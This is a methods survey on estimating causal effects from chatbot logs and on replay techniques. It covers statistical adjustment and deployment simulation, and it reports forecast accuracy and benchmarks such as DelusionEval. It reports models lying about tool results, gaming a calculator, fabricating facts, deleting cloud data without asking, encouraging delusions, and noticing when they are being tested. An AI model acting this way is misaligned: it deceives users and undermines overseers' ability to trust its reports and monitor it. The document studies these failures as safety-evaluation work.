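Here C is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, m₁ and m₀ are the predicted rates with and without it, and e(x) is the probability that it is present. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the predicted rates or the probabilities are correct, provided x includes all the confounders. Kireyev used a version of this method that averages over refused requests. For the open model Koala-13B, users whose requests were refused were 21 points less likely to continue than other users, but the adjusted difference was 3 points. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

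Weighting each turn by 1/P(the chat reaches this turn) can also correct for survival. In the second worked example, dividing by 30% and 10% restores the two groups to equal size and brings the rate at turn 50 back to 6%. But the analyst must be able to distinguish the groups using text from before users left.

### Confounders that earlier replies have changed

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether endorsing a user's false belief in the first two replies makes a model more likely to endorse it in the third. After the first endorsement, the user may escalate, which then influences both the second and third replies. Escalation therefore confounds the effect of the second reply on the third, but it is also one way the first reply affects the third.

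*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails here. Holding the escalation fixed blocks part of the first reply's effect. It can also cause *collider bias*, a false association between two factors that appears when an analysis conditions on something they both influence. The standard medical example is HIV treatment, which appears in *gfoRmula*, a guide to a statistical software package. Earlier treatment changes a patient's count of CD4 immune cells, which then influences later treatment and the risk of death.

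The *g-formula* lets the confounder respond to the earlier reply as it normally would. Let a₁ and a₂ be the first two replies and l the user's message between them. Leaving out the user's first message for simplicity,

P(B if the replies are a₁ and a₂) = Σₗ P(B | a₁, l, a₂) · P(l | a₁).

Suppose 50% of users escalate after an endorsement and 20% escalate otherwise. The table gives assumed rates of endorsement in the third reply.

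| First two replies | User escalated | User did not escalate | Result of the g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endorse | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Neither endorses | 20% | 4% | 7.2% |

The total effect is 12.8 points. Standardizing both groups to a 35% share of escalating users would give rates of 17% and 9.6%. The difference of 7.4 points is smaller because it leaves out the part of the effect that occurs through the user's reaction.

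Collider bias is less of a threat in chat logs than in medicine because users influence the model's replies only through their messages. An analyst who could hold all of those messages fixed in full would block that influence. The bias can return when the analysis uses a label such as "escalated" instead of the full message, because the label captures only part of it.

To apply the formula, an analyst has to model how each confounder responds to what came before. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* notes that this is harder when the confounders include several variables of different types. In a chat, the analyst would have to predict what users write next at every turn, and prediction errors could accumulate over 50 turns.

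*Marginal structural models* weight conversations instead of making these predictions, but the weights multiply from turn to turn. If each of ten replies had a 50% chance of taking the required form, a conversation in which all ten did so would have a weight of 1,024.

### Comparisons within one conversation

An analyst can also compare early and late replies in the same conversation. If Bᵢ is the label in conversation i and n is the number of conversations, the estimate is

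(1/n) Σᵢ (Bᵢ,late − Bᵢ,early).

Comparing turns within the same conversation removes any difference between conversations that stays constant, whether or not the log records it. Coding and support chats would each show no change. In the survival example, the chats that reach turn 50 also had a rate of 8% at turn 1, so the false rise would disappear.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant changed between the two turns. It fails if people raise painful subjects late in a chat, and it can fail if the behavior makes users leave. Suppose every chat has a 6% refusal rate at every turn, and users continue after 85% of refusals and 95% of other replies. In chats that reach turn 50, the user must have stayed after the reply at turn 1, so only 5.4% of those turn 1 replies are refusals. The rate at turn 50 is still 6%, because users have not yet had a chance to leave in response to that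 reply. The analyst can remove this false rise by keeping only chats that continued past turn 50, as long as refusals are equally likely to make users leave at both turns.

Much of the data also carries no information about change. If the behavior occurs in 1% of replies and the analyst compares one early and one late reply per chat, the two labels will differ in only about 200 of 10,000 chats.

Following one person across conversations has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared how people phrased messages in their last GPT-3.5 sessions and after switching to GPT-4. Their phrasing varied more after the switch, as it typically does when someone first tries a chatbot. Stable differences between people can't explain this increase, but users chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had started a different kind of project.

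### Natural experiments

A natural experiment occurs when something unrelated to users' needs determines who gets which context. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) uses one from a text crisis line staffed by volunteer counselors. Counselors choose their shifts, and texters' problems vary with the time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of morning conversations and 22% of afternoon conversations. But within a shift, the service assigns texters to counselors at random. Comparisons within shifts showed that simpler methods often overstated how strongly a counselor's style was related to the outcome.

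Zhang and colleagues also measured each counselor's style in one set of conversations and outcomes in another, because a cheerful client can make a counselor sound cheerful and also give a good rating. Similarly, if a provider's software assigns requests to servers at random within each region and hour, the provider could estimate the effects of the serving system, though not of the text.

**Staged rollouts.** Providers often release a new system prompt to some accounts before others. The analyst can then subtract the change in accounts that are still waiting:

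effect = (after − before, accounts with the new prompt) − (after − before, accounts without it).

If the rate rises from 2% to 3% among users with the new prompt and from 2% to 2.4% among users without it, the estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new prompt. The assumption would fail if, for example, the provider gave the prompt to its most active users first and their requests were changing faster than other users' requests.

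*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a rollout as seen by researchers outside the company. They were questioning Mistral's chatbot every day when Mistral moved their account to a new interface, about two weeks after it began moving accounts in phases. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length, and its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The new interface didn't state which model it used, so the change could have come from the model, its instructions or its settings. Mistral could have compared, on the same day, accounts it had already moved with accounts it hadn't.

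Before-and-after comparisons are weak when no group is still waiting for the change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compared two batches of an agent's conversations before each software update with two batches after it. After an April update, an index of the agent's behavior rose by 0.20 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.008 with robust standard errors but 0.29 after clustering on the four batches. The researchers treated the timing of the rise as a coincidence.

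The model's own randomness can also create comparable groups. In the WildChat logs, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of a Disney series, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev used such differences to study users. An analyst could also use them to test whether an early lapse leads to later ones. Later replies exist only if the user stays, so survival selection is still a problem. Users can also retry until they get an answer they like. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again.

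**Context-window limits.** When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the product has to drop or summarize old text. If the limit is 128,000 tokens, conversations of 127,000 and 129,000 tokens should be much alike apart from the missing text. The estimate is

effect = (rate just above the limit) − (rate just below it).

The comparison fails if something else happens at the limit, such as a switch to another model or a warning that prompts some users to start a new chat. It also measures only the loss of old text in very long conversations, so it doesn't show what happens as text builds up.

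### Lack of overlap at extreme lengths

All of these adjustments need *overlap*, meaning each kind of conversation must occur both with and without the feature. Overlap is often missing at extreme lengths. Suppose only 5 of 5,000 coding turns come after more than 300 earlier turns. Each of those 5 then gets a weight of 1,000, and a single lapse among them would put the estimated rate for long coding chats at 20%.

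Kireyev ran into this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky requests. For nearly half of those requests, the estimated probability of refusal was above 90%, so the model had answered few similar requests. The estimated effect of a refusal was −24.5 points using all the data and −18.0 after leaving out requests with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

Leaving out such cases makes the estimate more stable but changes the population it describes. Capping the weights keeps every case but introduces some bias. A prediction model can estimate the missing outcomes, but for 300-turn coding chats it would be extrapolating from other chats. The analyst may have to report that the effect can't be estimated from the logs and use edited replay, which adds or removes the context directly.

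### Negative controls and sensitivity analysis

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. For conversation length, the analyst can compare first replies in chats that later became long with first replies in chats that stayed short, since later length can't have affected the first reply. In the first worked example, the rates would be 4.0% in the chats that became long and 1.5% in those that stayed short. This difference reveals the confounding and would disappear after standardizing by topic. In the second example, the rate at turn 1 would be 8% in chats that reach turn 50 and 5.5% in the rest.

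A nonzero result can occur without confounding if the first reply affects how long the chat lasts. For example, if a refusal makes users leave, chats that become long will contain fewer refusals at turn 1. Confounding can also be present when the result is zero, because a confounder such as rising distress may appear only later in the conversation.

Dates can also serve as controls. *Reliability of AI Agents* checked whether scores changed when the agent's model vendor launched a new version, which shouldn't affect an agent that uses a fixed version. Only one of three launches was usable, because the other two fell too close to an update of the agent. To test a suspected New Year effect, an analyst could run the same comparison at many ordinary midnights and see how often a change as large as the New Year one appears.

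*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. In the simplest case, the bias equals

(q₁ − q₀) × d,

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of long and short chats that have the hidden feature, and d is how much it raises the rate. To explain an adjusted difference of 2.5 points, a feature that raises the rate by 5 points would have to be 50 points more common in long chats. A feature that raises the rate by only 2 points couldn't explain the difference alone.

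For matched pairs, *Rosenbaum's Γ* is the factor by which a hidden confounder would have to multiply the odds of having the feature before the result could lose statistical significance. Kireyev treats values of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 precise estimates exceeded 3 with at least one matching method. That threshold may be too low for conversation length. In the first worked example, the odds that a turn comes from a long chat are 13.5 times as high for support as for coding, so if the analyst had not recorded the topic, it could still explain a result with a Γ of 3.

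## Replaying logged conversations with a chosen model

Statistical adjustment can fail when there are hidden confounders. An analyst comparing two models can avoid this problem by giving both the same conversations. In *replay*, software cuts off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and has a chosen model write the next reply. OpenAI uses this to forecast how an unreleased model will behave, and calls it deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts against what ChatGPT users later encountered.

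### Five steps and their notation

Let X be the new model and Y the one that people already use. X → Y stands for X's replies to prefixes from Y's traffic, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering users who were talking to GPT-5.2. For a given behavior, r(X → Y) is the share of those replies that show it, and r(X) is the share in real traffic after X's release. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep everything up to and including each message and delete the rest.
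2. Have X write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the graders' instructions, and use r(X → Y) as the forecast of r(X).
5. After release, run the same graders on X's real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts came.

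The study drew about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment and 200,000 from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. Eleven of the 20 behavior categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tool results. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively but registered those for GPT-5.4 before looking at that model's traffic.

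Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. The first is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The second is based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers only nine categories, and the team converted scores on it into rates with a line fitted to only three earlier models.

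### How accurate the forecasts were

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
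| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, so anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the hacking was disappearing just before it tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecasts and real rates across 60 pairs of category and deployment. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones are usually common would also get a high correlation.

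Assuming no change from the previous model is therefore a harder standard to beat, and replay did not beat it overall. The registered test scored each forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of cases later found in N real replies and a lower score is better. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviors dominate this average. Replay's loss on fabricated facts nearly canceled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

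Replay predicted large changes better than the challenging prompts did. Among the disallowed-content categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 20 categories, replay got the direction right for about 84% of the large changes.

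Replay's estimate was also closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favors replay, because using the previous model's rate assumes no change and is bound to do badly where the change was large. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

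### Why the win over challenging prompts is not confirmatory

The final comparison of rate forecasts favored replay over challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team calculated the p-value by flipping the signs of the nine score differences in all 512 possible combinations, 24 of which gave an average at least as favorable to replay. The p-value doesn't have its usual meaning because the researchers had not fixed the whole analysis before they saw the outcomes.

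| Version of the analysis | p against previous rate | p against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, with improved replay, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team first looked at the outcomes on April 21. It then found a mistake in how it had calculated the challenging-prompts forecasts, and fixing it made those forecasts more accurate. It also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was.

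Both corrections weakened the case for replay, so there is no sign that the team was favoring its own method. But researchers who know a result may search harder for some errors than for others, and a p-value can't account for that. The April figure of 0.006 can't be used instead, because it comes from the faulty calculation. Williams and colleagues say that the final result should not be called confirmatory.

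### Separating replay faults from the effect of context

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own traffic:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4 with itself on the same kind of traffic, so apart from chance it should equal 1. If it doesn't, there is a problem with the replay environment, such as different sampling software or a search tool that returns different results. The second factor keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only the source of the prefixes, so it measures the effect of context.

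Because the factors multiply, their errors can cancel and make a forecast right by luck. If a faulty environment halves a rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast will look accurate.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from the production version, and say they have since fixed this. Privacy filters can also distort a replay. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (a safety report published with the model), removing personal details from conversations may have produced false positives for fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than for the other.

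The second factor is more interesting to an analyst studying context. The GPT-5.2 prefixes came from December and January and the GPT-5.4 prefixes from two weeks in March, so they differed in season, in what users wanted and in which model had written the earlier replies. The comparison measures the combined effect of these differences but can't separate them. It also averages over all conversations. If very long chats were 1% of the sample and the older prefixes inflated a behavior tenfold in those chats alone, the overall rate would rise by only 9%, assuming the behavior was otherwise equally common at all lengths.

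Replaying a model on its own traffic has become a routine check. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and found a median error of 1.5-fold, with several gaps too large to be chance. It then compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 in the same replay, rather than comparing replayed rates with production rates. If the replay misses 80% of a behavior in both models, the ratio of their rates is still correct, but it will be wrong if a fault affects one model more, for example because that model uses a faulty tool more often.

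OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. The fifth step therefore requires keeping a working copy of the old procedure, or at least rerunning the old forecast with the new procedure.

### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

Replay should make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, because the user's messages are real. GPT-5.2 labeled nearly all ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of production conversations. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor it. They found it in 0.12% of production conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of ordinary tests, depending on the type of test. Explicit statements about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018%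 of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the replay rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

Small differences in how tools behave can still affect whether a model suspects a test. A comment under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models often become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Such errors and changes also occur in real use, which might explain why replays without simulated tools aroused slightly less suspicion than production did.

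Evaluation awareness during replay seems to be more common in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks from Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so part of the gap may reflect how readily each model mentions evaluation.

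Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for Sol. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. But this comparison accounts for test awareness only if the models write down what they notice, and OpenAI also found that Astra can control the content of its reasoning better than Sol can.

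### Replaying tasks that use tools

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than replaying a chat, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Engineers often can't rebuild all these systems as they were. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 imitating the tools. To make its responses realistic, GPT-5.4 could consult:

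- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- network services, with permission to read but not to change anything.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw a real ending and a replayed one in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

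That result depends on the judge. The team improved the simulator's and judge's prompts over eight rounds, but GPT-5.4 played both roles, so the two could have shared blind spots. In later replays, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the replayed version 42% of the time for its own tasks and 42.6% for Astra's. The models and tasks had also changed, so a better judge is only one possible reason for the lower figures.

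Comparing behavior in replay with behavior in real use is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its rates of misbehavior were close to those in real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replay predicted more serious misbehavior than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. But fidelity probably declines over long tasks. Once the new model takes a different path from the old one, the simulator can rely less on the original conversation and has to invent more.

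### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't get OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, whose conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 of these chats. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

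The errors can be much larger for individual behaviors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and production rates. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. For the six categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at roughly the same rate as in production.

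Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deception categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with its rivals' private logs. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations. However, the grader was an OpenAI model and may have graded OpenAI's models too favorably.

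WildChat is a poor source for studying long conversations. About 67% of the sampled chats had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A researcher studying turn 50 would have to search the full million conversations for ones that long, and those would come from the few people who used a free research chatbot that heavily.

### Finding a shift that only the new model has

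Replay could also show whether a new model changes more over a long conversation than the old one did. The analyst would sort the logged prefixes into long and short, have both models reply to all of them, and calculate

[r_long(X → Y) − r_short(X → Y)] − [r_long(Y → Y) − r_short(Y → Y)].

A positive result means the behavior rises more with length in X than in Y. Williams and colleagues report replayed rates only for whole samples, not by conversation length or date, so their results don't show whether any GPT-5 model had a shift that its predecessor lacked.

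Using the same prefixes for both models removes differences in who was writing to each one, but long and short chats still differ. In the earlier example of a false shift, 10% of short chats and 60% of long ones were support chats, and the model's rate was 1% in coding chats and 6% in support chats. Suppose a new model's rate is also 1% in coding chats but 10% in support chats.

| | Short prefixes | Long prefixes | Difference |
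|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.5% | 4.0% | 2.5 points |
| New model | 1.9% | 6.4% | 4.5 points |

The new model seems to have an extra shift of 2 points, although length affects neither model. Standardizing by topic would remove this error too.

Long prefixes are also scarce. In 200,000 replayed turns, a behavior with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear about ten times. If 2% of the turns came late in long chats, those turns would contain 0.2 expected cases, and even a tenfold increase in the rate would produce only two. The analyst can sample more long prefixes and weight the results to correct for this. The analyst can also draw several replies to each prefix, which the logs don't contain. Extra replies give a more precise rate for that prefix, but they can't substitute for a wider variety of conversations.

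To test for date effects, the analyst could replay prefixes from each month of the past year with one model, on the same day and the same servers. This would rule out model updates and serving faults as causes of any difference between months, but users may still have asked for different things. The replay has to keep the original date line in each prefix, because software that inserts today's date would erase the effect under study. Search tools can also distort the results if they return this month's news in a conversation from last winter. Logs contain no future dates, so unedited replay can't show how a model will behave next January.

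### What a single replayed reply leaves out

Each replay stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. They were forecasting average rates, so the finding doesn't rule out errors in the small share of conversations that run very long.

The new model is also given a history that it might never have produced. Suppose the old model encouraged a user's delusion for 100 turns. The new model might continue to encourage it, even though it would have challenged the idea at turn 3 if it had written the earlier replies itself. Replay would then overstate the problem. If the new model is more flattering than the old one, replay would understate the problem, because the logged replies would contain less flattery than the new model's own. Users would also have reacted differently to the new model.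 If it refuses more often, more users may leave early, and there will be fewer long conversations.

OpenAI tests longer exchanges by having a language model play a difficult user in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and grading every reply from the model being tested. Unlike a logged user, the simulated user can respond to what that model says. But the conversations are deliberately hard, so their scores don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. Scores can also change a lot between reports. GPT-5.5's mental health score was 0.981 in OpenAI's April 2026 card and 0.820 in the July card, which may be due to a later version of the model or a change in the test.

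A random sample will usually miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything less common than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a new kind of misbehavior must be more common than that for the audit to find it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Sampling risky conversations more heavily would help if the failure occurs in contexts already considered risky, but not if it depends on a new tool, since no old conversation includes that tool.

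## Replaying conversations with part of the context changed

*Edited replay* tests which parts of a conversation a model reacts to. Software takes the start of a logged conversation, changes one feature of it, such as the date line or the assistant's earlier replies, and has the same model answer both the original and the altered version. Replaying unaltered conversations with a new model shows how the two models differ, but not which part of a conversation either one reacts to.

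### The estimand and why editing works as an experiment

Let e(h) be the edited version of a prefix h. For n prefixes drawn from the logs, the estimand is

τ = (1/n) Σᵢ [P(B | e(hᵢ), M) − P(B | hᵢ, M)],

the average change that the edit makes to the probability of behavior B. If the edit adds a feature c, τ is the average of Δ. If it removes c, τ is the average of −Δ. The two averages can differ in size because they cover different conversations. Deleting signs of distress measures their effect on users who were distressed, and inserting them measures their effect on users who were calm.

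Edited replay uses the same person's request in both versions of a conversation, unlike a comparison of logged chats, and the analyst decides which version contains the feature. A model can answer both versions many times, whereas a medical trial has to compare groups because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Running the versions in random order on the same servers also keeps a serving fault from affecting one more than the other.

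Like Δ, τ leaves out how a user would have reacted to different replies, as do the effects that Li and colleagues measured.

The model's own randomness remains. If the analyst draws k replies to each version of n prefixes, the variance of the estimate is about

(V + W/k) / n,

where V is the variance of the true effect across prefixes and W is the noise from drawing one reply to each version. With V = 0.04 and W = 0.30, for example, ten draws instead of one cut the variance from 0.34/n to 0.07/n, but a hundred draws only bring it down to 0.043/n. After that, only more conversations help. Making the model always choose its most probable token doesn't remove the noise either. Li and colleagues used that setting when they repeated 60 of their most influential edits, and only 43 gave the same verdict (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

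Random variation between replies distorts results more when the outcome is whether two replies differ. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last user message of 180 conversations with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of the history of at most 160 words. A second model judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do, such as by recommending a different product. It found that 44.7% of the no-history answers and 30.8% of the summary answers differed that much from the full-history answer. But Tannenbaum generated only one answer per version, and two answers to the same full history would sometimes differ that much too. If they did in 25% of cases, most of the 30.8% for summaries would be due to chance.

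Average scores don't have this problem because chance raises them as often as it lowers them. On a 0 to 4 scale of how well they satisfied the request, answers written with the full history scored 0.49 points higher than answers written with no history, but only 0.01 points higher than answers written with the summary.

### A catalog of edits

| Edit | What a change in behavior shows | What else the edit alters |
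|---|---|---|
| Cut the early turns | Something in them matters | Length and content together |
| Replace them with neutral text of equal length | Their content matters | Whether the conversation makes sense |
| Summarize them | Length, detail or wording matters beyond the main facts | Style, and sometimes who said what |
| Replace only the assistant's past replies | Earlier replies sustain the behavior | Whether the user's follow-ups make sense |
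| Rewrite one user message | That message's content or tone matters | Any other wording the rewriter touches |
| Change or remove the date | The stated date matters | Agreement with other clues to the date |

**Cutting earlier turns** is the easiest edit, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If a chat ends with "Which one would you choose?", a model given only that message may behave differently because the options are missing. Keeping the last few turns reduces this problem.

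**Neutral text.** Text that is neutral for one behavior may not be for another. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which studies how long contexts affect an agent's refusals, uses four kinds of padding: random tokens, unrelated prose, Wikipedia text related to the task, and a mix of other harmful and harmless tasks. Related text is risky because a passage about fraud could itself make a model more likely to refuse. Huang and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages for most conversations but random Python code where the suspected problem was carried-over code. An analyst who gets the same result with two very different fillers can be more confident that the filler isn't causing it.

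Replacing a model's past replies with summaries can change the form of its next reply, even if the summaries keep the facts. When Huang and colleagues replaced each past reply with one sentence, the median new reply became about 25% shorter. A grader might then find fewer lapses just because the replies are shorter.

Replacing the assistant's past replies leaves the user's messages unchanged, so it tests whether those replies keep a behavior going. The result depends on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with a neutral word, four models scored better on average, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149.

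*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes people working on a board with an AI coach. The researchers first simulated whole conversations, but these didn't resemble the human ones, so they rewrote single user messages and kept the history, the board and the assistant the same. The rewrites had similar effects in four models from three companies. The size of the effects depended partly on how often each model gave the kind of response being measured without the rewrite.

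Rewriting part of a conversation to change one feature also changes some incidental wording. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), a study of how models simulate opinions in online discussions, includes a plain paraphrase as a control. If the paraphrase shifts behavior as much as the intended edit does, the intended feature probably isn't the cause. Three people checked 540 of the revisions to see whether each made the intended change, fitted the conversation and stayed on the same subject.

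The analyst can change only the date line, as the developer Rob Lynch did to compare May with December. Removing the line is a different test, because the model then has to infer a date. A new date may contradict the rest of the prefix, for example if the system prompt gives the year as 2030 and the search results are from 2026. Moving every date in the conversation by the same amount avoids some contradictions. The analyst also needs several ordinary dates for comparison.

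Changing the stated date in a replayed conversation lets a provider test how a model responds to a date such as next January before it arrives, which unedited replay can't do. If the model's behavior doesn't change, that only rules out an effect of the stated date, because a model's verb tenses can still follow its training data, as van Adrichem and colleagues found.

### Separating length from content

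A shortened conversation differs from the full one in both length and content. A *factorial design* varies the two separately. Suppose every version of a conversation ends with the same exchange and the same final message. The 20 or 200 messages before that are either the real ones or unrelated chat of equal length. These rates of endorsing a delusion are invented for illustration.

| | Unrelated chat | Real conversation |
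|---|---|---|
| 20 earlier messages | 4% | 10% |
| 200 earlier messages | 6% | 24% |

Extra messages from the real conversation add 14 points, while the same amount of unrelated text adds only 2. The 12-point difference is the *interaction*, (24 − 10) − (6 − 4). An analyst with only the real conversations would see the 14-point rise and might attribute it to length. This model would mainly be reacting to the amount of delusional material it had read, so a cap on chat length would help mostly by limiting that material.

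Interactions take a lot of data to measure because the noise from all four cells adds up. Detecting an interaction half as large as a simple difference between two cells takes about eight times as many conversations per cell.

Jain and colleagues came close to this design in their study of sycophantic advice, because they used unrelated chats of the same length as the students' own chats. So for Gemini 2.5 Pro, text of any kind might account for about 9 of the 12 points that a student's chats added. The memory profiles can't serve as the short personal version because they came with an instruction to personalize.

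### DelusionEval

For DelusionEval, published in August 2026, Moore and colleagues split the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. They looked for 16 chatbot behaviors in five categories: sycophancy, delusional content, relationship claims such as romantic interest, facilitating harm, and discouraging harm. After automatic filtering, eight researchers reviewed candidate windows and kept up to 50 per behavior. That left 589 different histories containing 12,591 messages.

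At each user message in a window, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which GPT-5.1 graded. The next test used the original transcript, with the original chatbot's replies instead of the tested model's. Every model therefore received the same histories, and a model's early mistake couldn't affect its later scores.

The rates of delusional content ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70.0% for Grok 4.20. The grading method came from the team's earlier work and had matched human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

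To test the effect of context, the team added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window and had GPT-5.4 reply again. In this test, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 added messages.

That comparison is limited because the self-harm windows came from only six people and were not the same at every depth. The team counted a deeper test only if all the requested earlier messages existed, which excluded truncated histories but also windows near the start of a conversation. The 41.1% therefore comes from later parts of long conversations, while the 30.0% also includes earlier parts. If users' messages were harder to handle later on, that would explain some of the rise. The team published a version with the same windows at every depth for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

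Added history also contains more replies that already show the behavior. To separate this from depth, Moore and colleagues fitted

y = α + β_d · (N/100) + β_p · (p/0.1) + ε.

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier assistant replies in the context that showed the same behavior. The coefficient β_d is the change from adding 100 messages while p stays the same.

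| Category | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|
| Relationship claims | About +6 points |
| Delusional content | About +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Facilitating harm | Not distinguishable from zero |

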